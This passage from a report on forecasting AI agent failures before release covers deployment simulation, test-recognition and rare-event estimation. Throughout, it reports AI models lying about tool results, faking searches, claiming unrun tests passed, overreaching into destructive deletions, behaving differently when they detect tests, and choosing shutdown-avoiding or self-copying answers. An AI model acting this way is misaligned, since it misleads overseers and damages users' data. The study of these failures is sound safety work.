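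The researchers don't offer these figures as forecasts. In the SNARE paper, Qu and colleagues call theirs elicitation rates, meaning how often they could provoke the behaviour, and say that ordinary, unpressured tasks would give lower ones. They also call the rates from fixed sets of scenarios "lower bounds". That is reasonable if they mean how often a determined tester could provoke the behaviour, but it would be wrong for real use, because a fixed set in which every scenario contains a trap can easily overstate that rate too.

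Ji and colleagues warn that their results don't predict incidents in products that ask for confirmation, because they turned confirmation off. Their simplified test systems also lacked the background information that a real operator would use to work out which target the user meant. All three benchmarks tested versions of products with models that developers have since replaced. An agent may behave better when it recognises a test. Replaying real traffic can help with several of these problems.

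The benchmarks are more useful for comparing two versions of a product under the same conditions, or for supplying one of the rates in the weighted sum. In a repeat of the OverEager-Gen test, Claude Code overreached in 45% of the scenarios about configuration files, 8% of those about clean-ups, and none of those about destroying data. The overall rate of 12.4% depends on how many scenarios of each kind the test included.

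To use the 8%, a developer needs to know how often real clean-ups contain a comparable trap. Suppose 1 session in 500 is a clean-up, and 1 clean-up in 100 involves a folder containing something like that password file. The forecast is then 10,000,000 × 1/500 × 1/100 × 8%, or 16 overreaches a day. Applying the 8% to every session would give 800,000 a day.

### What a test report has to state

A reader can convert a test result into a daily count only if the report gives:

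- the number of overreaches and the number of trials, including trials in which the agent refused, asked a question or ran out of time
- the number of different scenarios, the runs of each, and the scenarios in which the overreaches occurred
- whether one trial corresponds to an action, a request or a whole session
- how the testers chose the scenarios, and what share of real sessions involves the same conditions
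- the exact model and product, with the permission settings and safeguards that users will have
- what counted as an overreach, and how often people disagreed with the scoring
- the number of sessions the developer expects per day

A developer can easily publish most of this, because the testers already have it. The share of real sessions is harder to publish because it requires an analysis of how people use the product. Outsiders can't do that analysis, and the developer may want to keep it confidential. The developer could instead do the multiplication itself and publish the result with its range. If all 2,000 trials were independent clean-ups, the result would be 6 to 88 overreaches a day in clean-up sessions, with no estimate for other sessions.

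## How well forecasts made before release have matched real use

Most of the corrections in the previous section deal with scenarios that testers wrote. If an earlier version of an agent is already in use, its developer can instead replay real requests to see how the new version handles them, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI has compared some of the resulting forecasts with its models' behavior after release, which gives some idea of how far a team can trust such forecasts.

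### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's procedure. It has five steps:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations with the current model, and take a uniform random sample of user messages. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
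2. Have the new model write its own reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply, using fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast, which the developer can publish before release.
5. After release, run the same graders on a sample of the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

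A uniform sample includes each type of request about as often as it occurs in real use, so the developer doesn't need to estimate separate weights for clean-ups, live systems and everything else.

Suppose the invented agent's developer replays 200,000 turns from an earlier version and finds 60 overreaches, or 0.03% per turn. At 50 million turns a day, the forecast is 15,000 overreaches a day, the same as the original estimate from 3 failures in 2,000 trials. If the turns are independent, the 95% range is 11,400 to 19,300, compared with 3,100 to 43,800 before. This range accounts only for chance, not for differences between the replay and real use, which caused OpenAI's largest errors.

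Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all overreaches both times, the forecast can match the outcome even though both are half the true rate.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving banned content, such as harassment, and others involving misconduct, such as lying about a tool's results. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything from the coding agent Codex, so these results are about chat.

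The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the team froze them on 20 April 2026, before looking at the outcomes. By then the model had been released and the team had improved the simulation. An earlier set, registered before the release, did somewhat worse. The team reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models came out.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

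A team may only need to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test for banned content, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times, and the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

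This is good evidence for using representative traffic, though the numbers are small. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, where the simulation was right every time and the difficult prompts were right twice. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremist content, which no model had produced in that test, so the test couldn't show a change. The simulation's one miss was on sexual content from GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of a third but the real rate rose by two thirds.

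The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, including some of the best and worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
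| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools. The rate tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer that had relied on the old rate would have expected only a third of the new rate.

### Where the forecasts failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it has run a search. The simulation suggested that this behaviour would almost disappear with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common in real use. In a product with 50 million turns a day, a team would have expected 850 cases a day and seen 17,600.

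The simulation had done better when calculator hacking first appeared, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their automated search after release and found that it would have discovered the problem beforehand. Calculator hacking was fairly common, though, so this success is weak evidence that the search would find a rarer new failure. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which rules out issue B, the damaged databases.

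The simulation also had to compete with a much cheaper method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The team scored both methods on each behaviour with this formula:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

N is the number of real replies graded after release, K is the number flagged, and p is the forecast rate. A low score means the real count was likely given the forecast. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, so there is no evidence it was more accurate overall.

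That average is sensitive to an error in a single rate. The simulation first came out slightly ahead because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old-rate method look less accurate than it was. The team found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it removed the simulation's lead. Fabricated facts still add more to the simulation's error than any other behaviour, and OpenAI considers its grader for them relatively imprecise.

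Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the most important ones to get right. However, the old-rate method is bound to be wrong by at least that much for all 11, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. For the other nine behaviours, the simulation had the smaller error only three times.

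The errors are more worrying than their median size alone would indicate, because the largest were all underestimates. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than a factor of two, and none was too high by more than a factor of about 1.5.

The invented agent's developer forecast 15,000 overreaches a day, and the limit of 10 million small losses a year is about 1.8 times that rate. Five of OpenAI's 20 forecasts were too low by more than that factor. Issue A, the stray deletions, would move ahead of issue B in the queue at 40,000 a day, which is 2.7 times the forecast, and 3 of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than that. If forecasts for overreach are about as reliable as OpenAI's, there is roughly a one in four chance that A is over its limit and a 15% chance that the team should fix it before B. These odds rest on only 20 behaviours from one release, but they are more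 realistic than the range of 11,400 to 19,300.

### Separating a poor simulation from a change in use

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product, or because people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate)

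The first ratio measures the change in use, since the model and the simulation are the same on both sides. The second measures the quality of the simulation, since the model and the conversations are the same.

The two errors can offset each other. Suppose a replay on the old conversations forecasts 20 failures in 100,000, the real rate is 30, and a replay on the new conversations gives 10. The forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5, but the simulation missed two thirds of the failures, and the change in use offset half of that error. A team that checked only the total error would have too much confidence in its next forecast.

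For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with the actual factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation before release, when they can't yet observe future users.

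When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations for the GPT-5.6 system card, the median simulation error was a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misconduct. These figures measure only simulation error, so they don't show how accurate the GPT-5.6 forecasts were.

The same card reduces the problem by comparing one simulation with another. A developer can turn this comparison into a forecast by multiplying the old version's real failure rate by the ratio of the new version's simulated rate to the old version's. Suppose the old version overreaches in 0.02% of real turns, and the simulated rates are 0.010% for the old version and 0.015% for the new one. The forecast is 0.02% × 1.5, or 0.03%. If the simulation misses the same share of failures in both versions, that error cancels out. This method doesn't work for a failure that the old version never produced, because there is no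 old rate to multiply.

Changes in use had a smaller effect in OpenAI's data, but they may matter more for agents. Rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week even while one model was in service. For the median behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the most recent conversations would probably have improved their forecasts.

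They also warn that their results don't cover sudden changes in what a model can do. A sudden change in who uses it could cause similar problems. OpenAI's agents gained users so quickly between late July and late September 2026 that, even if every July user had stayed, roughly 70% of September's users would have been new. A replay of July's sessions would have included none from these new users.

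### Whether a model behaves differently in a test

The weighted sum in the previous section corrects for testing too many risky situations, but not for a model behaving better because it detects that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of the model's work as tests or real use. The copies labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, seem to have revealed the tests.

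A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation of its alignment in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In the conventional coding and mathematics tests, it never mentioned one, even though the copies could identify nearly all of those tests. The 99% figure therefore measures how recognisable the tests are, not how often recognition changed what the model did.

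If recognising a test changes how an agent behaves, the effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose the invented agent recognises 90% of its trials as tests, and overreaches a tenth as often in those trials as in the rest. A rate of 0.15% across all 2,000 trials would then mean 0.79% in the trials it took for real work. If it never suspects a test in real use, it will overreach 79,000 times a day instead of the forecast 15,000. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would recognise most of those too. The forecast could also be too high, if an agent takes more risks when it thinks nothing is real.

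Newer models have the same problem. Apollo Research, a testing organisation quoted in the AI publication Transformer, thought GPT-6 Astra recognised tests too often for its low rates of misbehaviour to be strong evidence either way. Replaying real traffic avoids most of this difficulty, at least in chat.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying a chat message is harmless because the new reply goes only to a grader. But an agent that replays a real task could delete files or leak data, which is the damage the developer is trying to predict. The files and services may also have changed since the original session.

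OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent runs a command, this tool simulator produces the response the agent would probably have received. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 task records from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, having GPT-5.5 continue tasks that employees had given to GPT-5.4.

The tool simulator had four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result
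- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could safely run commands
- a database of past commands and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed a judge model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without the aids, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

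The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, though they also strengthened the judge. For the GPT-5.6 card, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it picked the simulated ending only 42% of the time, so the simulator still has some room to improve.

Realistic sessions also don't guarantee an accurate failure rate. If the simulation doubled the rate of overreach from 0.15% to 0.3%, 99.7% of sessions would still contain no overreach, and the judge's score would hardly change. Comparing the rates of misbehaviour in replayed and real sessions is a more relevant check. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. This is a good sign for the simulation, but the test didn't forecast a new model's behaviour.

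In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to compare the model with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. For example, it more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on what code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question.

Serious misbehaviour (level 3 on OpenAI's scale) occurred in 0.01% of replayed turns with both models. At 50 million turns a day, that would be about 5,000 cases a day, though the rate is rounded, so the number could be anywhere from 2,500 to 7,500. OpenAI warns against treating its internal results as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Its employees may give the agent longer or riskier tasks than most customers do, and may also notice problems sooner.

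The GPT-5.6 card provides a partial check on the simulation. OpenAI monitored employees' sessions and found a rise in serious misbehaviour similar to the simulated one.

### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Only the developer has access to users' recent conversations with its product. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote.

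Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. That is surprisingly accurate for forecasts based on conversations two or three years old, and would often be enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one. The conversations are less useful for comparing models. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

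The forecasts were much less accurate for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. The errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. This figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight kinds of misconduct, which include these six. They may have calculated the two averages differently, in which case a few extreme misses could account for much of the 37. The exact ratio is therefore less reliable than the general finding that the forecasts were much worse for these behaviours.

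About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so a model had few chances to misuse a tool or abandon a long task. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex, so the study didn't test whether public chats can predict how a coding agent behaves. An outside auditor shouldn't use public chats to estimate the invented agent's overreach rate.

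### Grading real sessions directly

Researchers can also grade past sessions without replaying them. One group did this with 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public collection and from their own work. A language model judged the sessions, and a second model challenged each serious finding. In 1.8% of sessions, the agent severely overstated its success, for example by reporting that tests had passed when it had never run them.

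At 10 million sessions a day, 1.8% would be 180,000 cases a day. Sampling error alone would put the range at about 150,000 to 210,000, but how the sessions were chosen matters more. People who share their sessions publicly, and researchers who study agents, may work quite differently from other users. The 1.8% also covers several models doing different kinds of work, so a developer can't apply it to a single agent.

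OpenAI tracks a similar behaviour in ChatGPT, where GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work as complete in 0.26% of replies. This is a rate per reply, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.8% figure. If each reply independently had a 0.26% chance of containing the behaviour, about 1.8% of seven-reply sessions would contain at least one case. The two studies used different definitions and products, so the match is partly luck, but the difference in units could explain much of the gap between the two rates.

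Grading real sessions avoids the errors of simulation, but it can only measure versions already in use, which is its main drawback for a team deciding whether to release. It works best alongside a replay, because the developer can then multiply the old version's real rate by the simulated change.

### The missing check on agents outside the company

The GPT-5.4 study compared forecasts with outcomes for chat, and the coding studies used OpenAI's own employees. Neither the June research nor the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards compare a forecast of how often an agent would misbehave for outside users with a count of how often it did. To trust a forecast for the invented agent, a team would need that comparison more than any other evidence.

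Even in chat, OpenAI couldn't check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real rates, because by July it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the original graders and running them again after release, even if it has since made improvements.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer result from internal work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools, so it should now be able to collect the real rates needed to check the simulated result.

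The check wouldn't need much data for a failure as common as the invented agent's overreach. At 0.03% per turn, a sample of about 333,000 turns should contain about 100 overreaches, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 20%. The agent handles that many turns in ten minutes, but rates vary from week to week, so the developer should spread the sample over several weeks. It would still be grading only a tiny share of the agent's traffic.

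## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Replayed traffic can't measure failures much rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the worst outcomes are far rarer. The developer of the invented agent tolerates one business closure a year, or 2.7 closures per 10 billion sessions. By the rule of three, the team would need about 11 billion trials without a closure to be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit.

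The table repeats the calculation for all four of the developer's limits, assuming that a trial costs $1.

| Severity of one event | Limit per session | Failure-free trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under $1,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 1,100 | $1,100 |
| Loss of $1,000 to $100,000 | 2.7 in 1 million | 1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Loss of $100,000 or more | 2.7 in 100 million | 110 million | $110 million |
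| A business closes | 2.7 in 10 billion | 11 billion | $11 billion |

Eleven billion trials would match three years of the agent's entire traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 simulated customer-service sessions at the digital bank Nubank ran in under ten minutes. At ten minutes per hundred, running 11 billion trials one batch after another would take about 2,000 years, so the developer would have to run thousands of batches at once.

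Even then, a good agent could easily fail the test. One that closed businesses at half the permitted rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 11 billion trials without a closure.

### The older argument about software

Engineers had this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years.

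Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

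The other shortcut is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the invented agent attempts a ruinous command in 1 in 100,000 sessions, and a separate classifier misses 1 in 10,000 ruinous commands. Multiplying gives a failure rate of 1 in a billion sessions, which is correct only if the two fail independently. They may not, because the classifier may be especially likely to miss the strange commands that a confused agent issues. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates.

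Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged a similar limit in 1993, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

These arguments apply to an agent if the team only counts passes and failures. But a language model chooses its words by sampling from explicit probabilities, so a tester can sometimes see how close the model came to failing in a trial it passed.

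### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use these near misses to forecast failures that never appear in the test. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour (the "elicitation probability", p). They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of requests, and extend the trend to the number expected in deployment.

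The method first converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, the method assumes that the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces this straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one request in n will exceed is then:

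ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Suppose the invented agent's developer tests 1,000 different requests. To keep the arithmetic short, take two points instead of ten. One request in 100 has at least a 1 in 1 million chance of making the agent wipe a live database, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The fitted line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, which gives these forecasts:

| One request in... | Chance of a wiped database is at least | Source |
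|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 10 million | 16% | Forecast |

Written as powers of ten, the first two probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by two thirds, so the next probability is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%.

If each session contains one request, adding up the chances over 10 million sessions gives about 13 wiped databases a day. About 12 of them come from requests rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the test probably didn't include. If the team had run each of its 1,000 requests once, it would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures.

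The forecast is very sensitive to the highest scores. If the one-in-1,000 request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance for the one-in-10-million request would fall from 16% to 0.4%, and the forecast total from 13 failures a day to less than one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from at most 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results from larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that assumes all the scores follow a normal distribution.

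To study harmful actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under them. Each question had one answer in which the model would gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The table converts the average errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

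| Forecast | Error with the tail method | Error with the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that any request produces a specific harmful text | 50 | 250 |
| Chance of at least one such text across all requests | 20 | 320 |
| Share of requests likely to produce a harmful keyword | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Highest chance that any system prompt leads to a harmful action | 1.5 | 1.9 |
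| Share of system prompts that lead to a harmful action | 11 | 13,000 |

The last two rows include only cases in which no system prompt in the test had made the harmful answer more likely than not. The factor of 1.5 is less impressive than it looks, because an already fairly high probability can't rise much further. The factor of 11 is more relevant to a team that wants to count failures. The model was choosing between two written answers, and Jones and colleagues warn that it might behave differently in an open-ended task.

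Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. When 900 requests were used to forecast the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all test sizes.

These experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000. Going from 2,000 trials to the invented agent's 3.65 billion sessions a year means extrapolating by a factor of about 1.8 million. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests, but no experiment has tested an extrapolation that large. To stay within the tested range, the team would need to run trials on about 3.7 million different requests.

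### When the test misses a rare kind of request

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works out where the errors come from. An earlier version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*.

Random noise usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that about 1 request in 1,000 would exceed the top score from a sample of 1,000. On the logarithmic scale the line uses, that score is on average rarer than this, so the line climbs too steeply. This fits the original results, in which the forecast for the riskiest request was too low only 34% of the time. For safety decisions, overestimating the risk is usually better than underestimating it.

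The forecast can be far too low, however, if real use includes a rare, risky kind of request that the test lacks. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 involves a folder that is secretly shared with a live system. A test of 2,000 random requests has an 82% chance of including no such sessions, but the agent will handle 1,000 of them every day. If the test includes none, the fitted line will describe only ordinary requests. A better curve might not help, because the scores on ordinary requests may contain no information about shared folders.

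Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates with real requests too. They took messages marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This is a narrow behaviour on an unusual set of messages, but it shows that a team can't rely on the usual tendency of forecasts to overestimate the risk.

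As a remedy, they propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about 3. Training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. They checked for this in one version of the game and found no leaks, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

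### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling takes a more direct approach. The team makes an altered copy of the model that fails much more often, runs the copy, and gives each failure less weight to correct for the alteration. The estimate from k runs is:

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

Here p(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x, and q(x) is the altered copy's.

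Suppose the agent deletes the wrong folder in 1 in 100,000 runs of some request, and the copy does so in 1 in 10 runs. In 500 runs, the copy will fail about 50 times. The original is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of these failures, so each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the original is 50 × 1/10,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. With the original model, the team would need about 5 million runs to see 50 failures.

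Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this method on five small open models. They made the unsafe copies by adding a signal to each model's internal activity that pushed it towards harmful answers. Importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the runs, and could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs. It also worked for false or flattering answers to harmless questions.

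Each estimate applies to one exact request, and a small change in wording can change it greatly. For one harmful request, the worst of 25 rewordings raised a model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A team therefore needs a representative set of requests before it can use these estimates to predict how often the model will fail in deployment.

Importance sampling can also miss a type of failure that is rare in the altered copy. Suppose the original agent destroys the folder by overwriting it in another 1 in 10,000 runs, and the copy is no more likely to do this. The copy then has a 95% chance of never overwriting the folder in 500 runs. If it never does, the team would still estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 11 times that. If one run did overwrite the folder, that failure would count in full and make the estimate about 18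 times the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the altered copy to stay close to the original while failing more often. They estimated events as rare as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling needs, including the computing used to train the copy.

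However, most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a passage of at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words). When the event required three words, the method was at most 35 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and it was less efficient for the more common combinations. Yang and colleagues also warn that the runs can look consistent even when the copy misses important ways of failing.

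Pernice and Aranguri (2026) claim in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts* that their method can estimate rare failures with 30 times fewer runs. They blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. The compliance rates formed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, and asked which of them it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method sorted the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This comparison is narrower than the title implies, because a method can sort requests well without estimating each one's rate accurately. The results cover only one small model, and a reader pointed out that the line would miss failures that the less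 safe version doesn't share.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rate of a severe failure in stages without altering the model, which outside testers usually can't do. If 10% of requests pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, the rate at the third level is 1 in 1,000. The method searches near the requests that passed each level, so it needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But its requests are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues say the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

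### What carries over to long agent sessions

None of these studies measured an agent's failures while it worked on a real computer. Doing so is hard mainly because each trial is expensive, sessions are long, and the agent's surroundings have to be reproduced.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents took an average of about 30 steps on coding and terminal tasks, and up to 200. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each would require 100,000 such sessions, which would cost $100,000 at $1 each. Even then, 100 runs per request would be too few to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure from a 1 in 1 million chance.

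The extreme-value method takes much less computation when the team can calculate a probability directly from the model, without generating any replies. Jones and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, calculating the probability of one fixed text. A developer could take recorded sessions, stop just before a risky step, and calculate how likely the agent is to issue a particular delete command. This direct calculation is the part of the method most likely to carry over to agents, but it would miss any command the team didn't list, and it wouldn't work for a failure that builds up through many acceptable steps.

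Importance sampling carries over less well, because its correction multiplies together one factor for every token. If the original and the copy differ by 1% in the same direction on each token, the correction changes by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and about 200 million billion over 4,000. Real differences partly cancel out, but a few runs could still dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, but they haven't tested it.

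A team could keep the importance weights manageable by using the altered copy only for one decisive action and the original model for everything else. Angell and colleagues do something similar within a single answer, using the altered copy for the first few tokens and the original for the rest. Whether this works for agents is an open question.

Tools are as difficult to reproduce here as in replays of recorded sessions, where Williams and colleagues call them the hardest case. Nubank replaced every tool that could change anything with a fake one, so its simulations didn't test side effects. A similar test of the invented agent would record the command in issue B but not the damage to the database. A copy of the agent that the team has altered to fail would be dangerous with real tools, so the team would need to run it in an isolated replica.

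For now, the most practical method is probably to break a rare failure into parts that are common enough to measure. Issue C, in which a company loses all its records and closes, occurs in 1 in 100 billion sessions. Suppose it requires three things:

- the agent has access to all of a company's records, in a confusing layout (1 in 1 million sessions)
- it issues a destructive command in that situation (1 in 1,000)
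- the company has no usable backup (1 in 100)

The team can estimate the first from its traffic and the third from a survey of customers. It can measure the second with about 10,000 trials in a replica, which should produce about ten failures. This takes far fewer than 11 billion trials, but errors in the estimates multiply. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 27. The parts may also be related, since a company with confusing records is probably less likely to have a good backup.

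### What these estimates can do for a worst-case ranking

Issue C should close about 0.04 businesses a year, a factor of 27 below the limit of one. In the misuse experiments, the tail method was off by average factors of 20 and 50 on the two forecasts closest to this one. An estimate with errors that large wouldn't be enough to clear C for release.

It also wouldn't settle where C ranks by expected harm. C costs users an estimated $5,000 a day, but if that estimate is off by up to a factor of 50 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from $100 to $250,000. C would be trivial at the low end but more than three times as harmful as issue A at the high end.

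Rough estimates are more useful when a failure's estimated rate is far from the limit. If the team forecasts one closure every 10,000 years, the agent would still meet the limit even if closures happened 100 times as often as forecast. Rough estimates also help a team that ranks failures by worst credible outcome, because it can drop disasters that are extremely unlikely even at full deployment volume. But the team has to describe a failure before it can estimate its rate, so low estimates for every disaster on its list don't rule out one that nobody thought of.

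Real use eventually provides better evidence, but very slowly for the worst outcomes. If the agent's first 10 million sessions pass without a closure, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10 million, which could still mean three closures a day. After a year without a closure, the team could rule out a rate above three a year, but confirming the limit would take three years without one. But the team can check before release that a deleted folder comes back intact from the 30-day bin, which takes only a few trials.

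## Why the same action does different damage to different users

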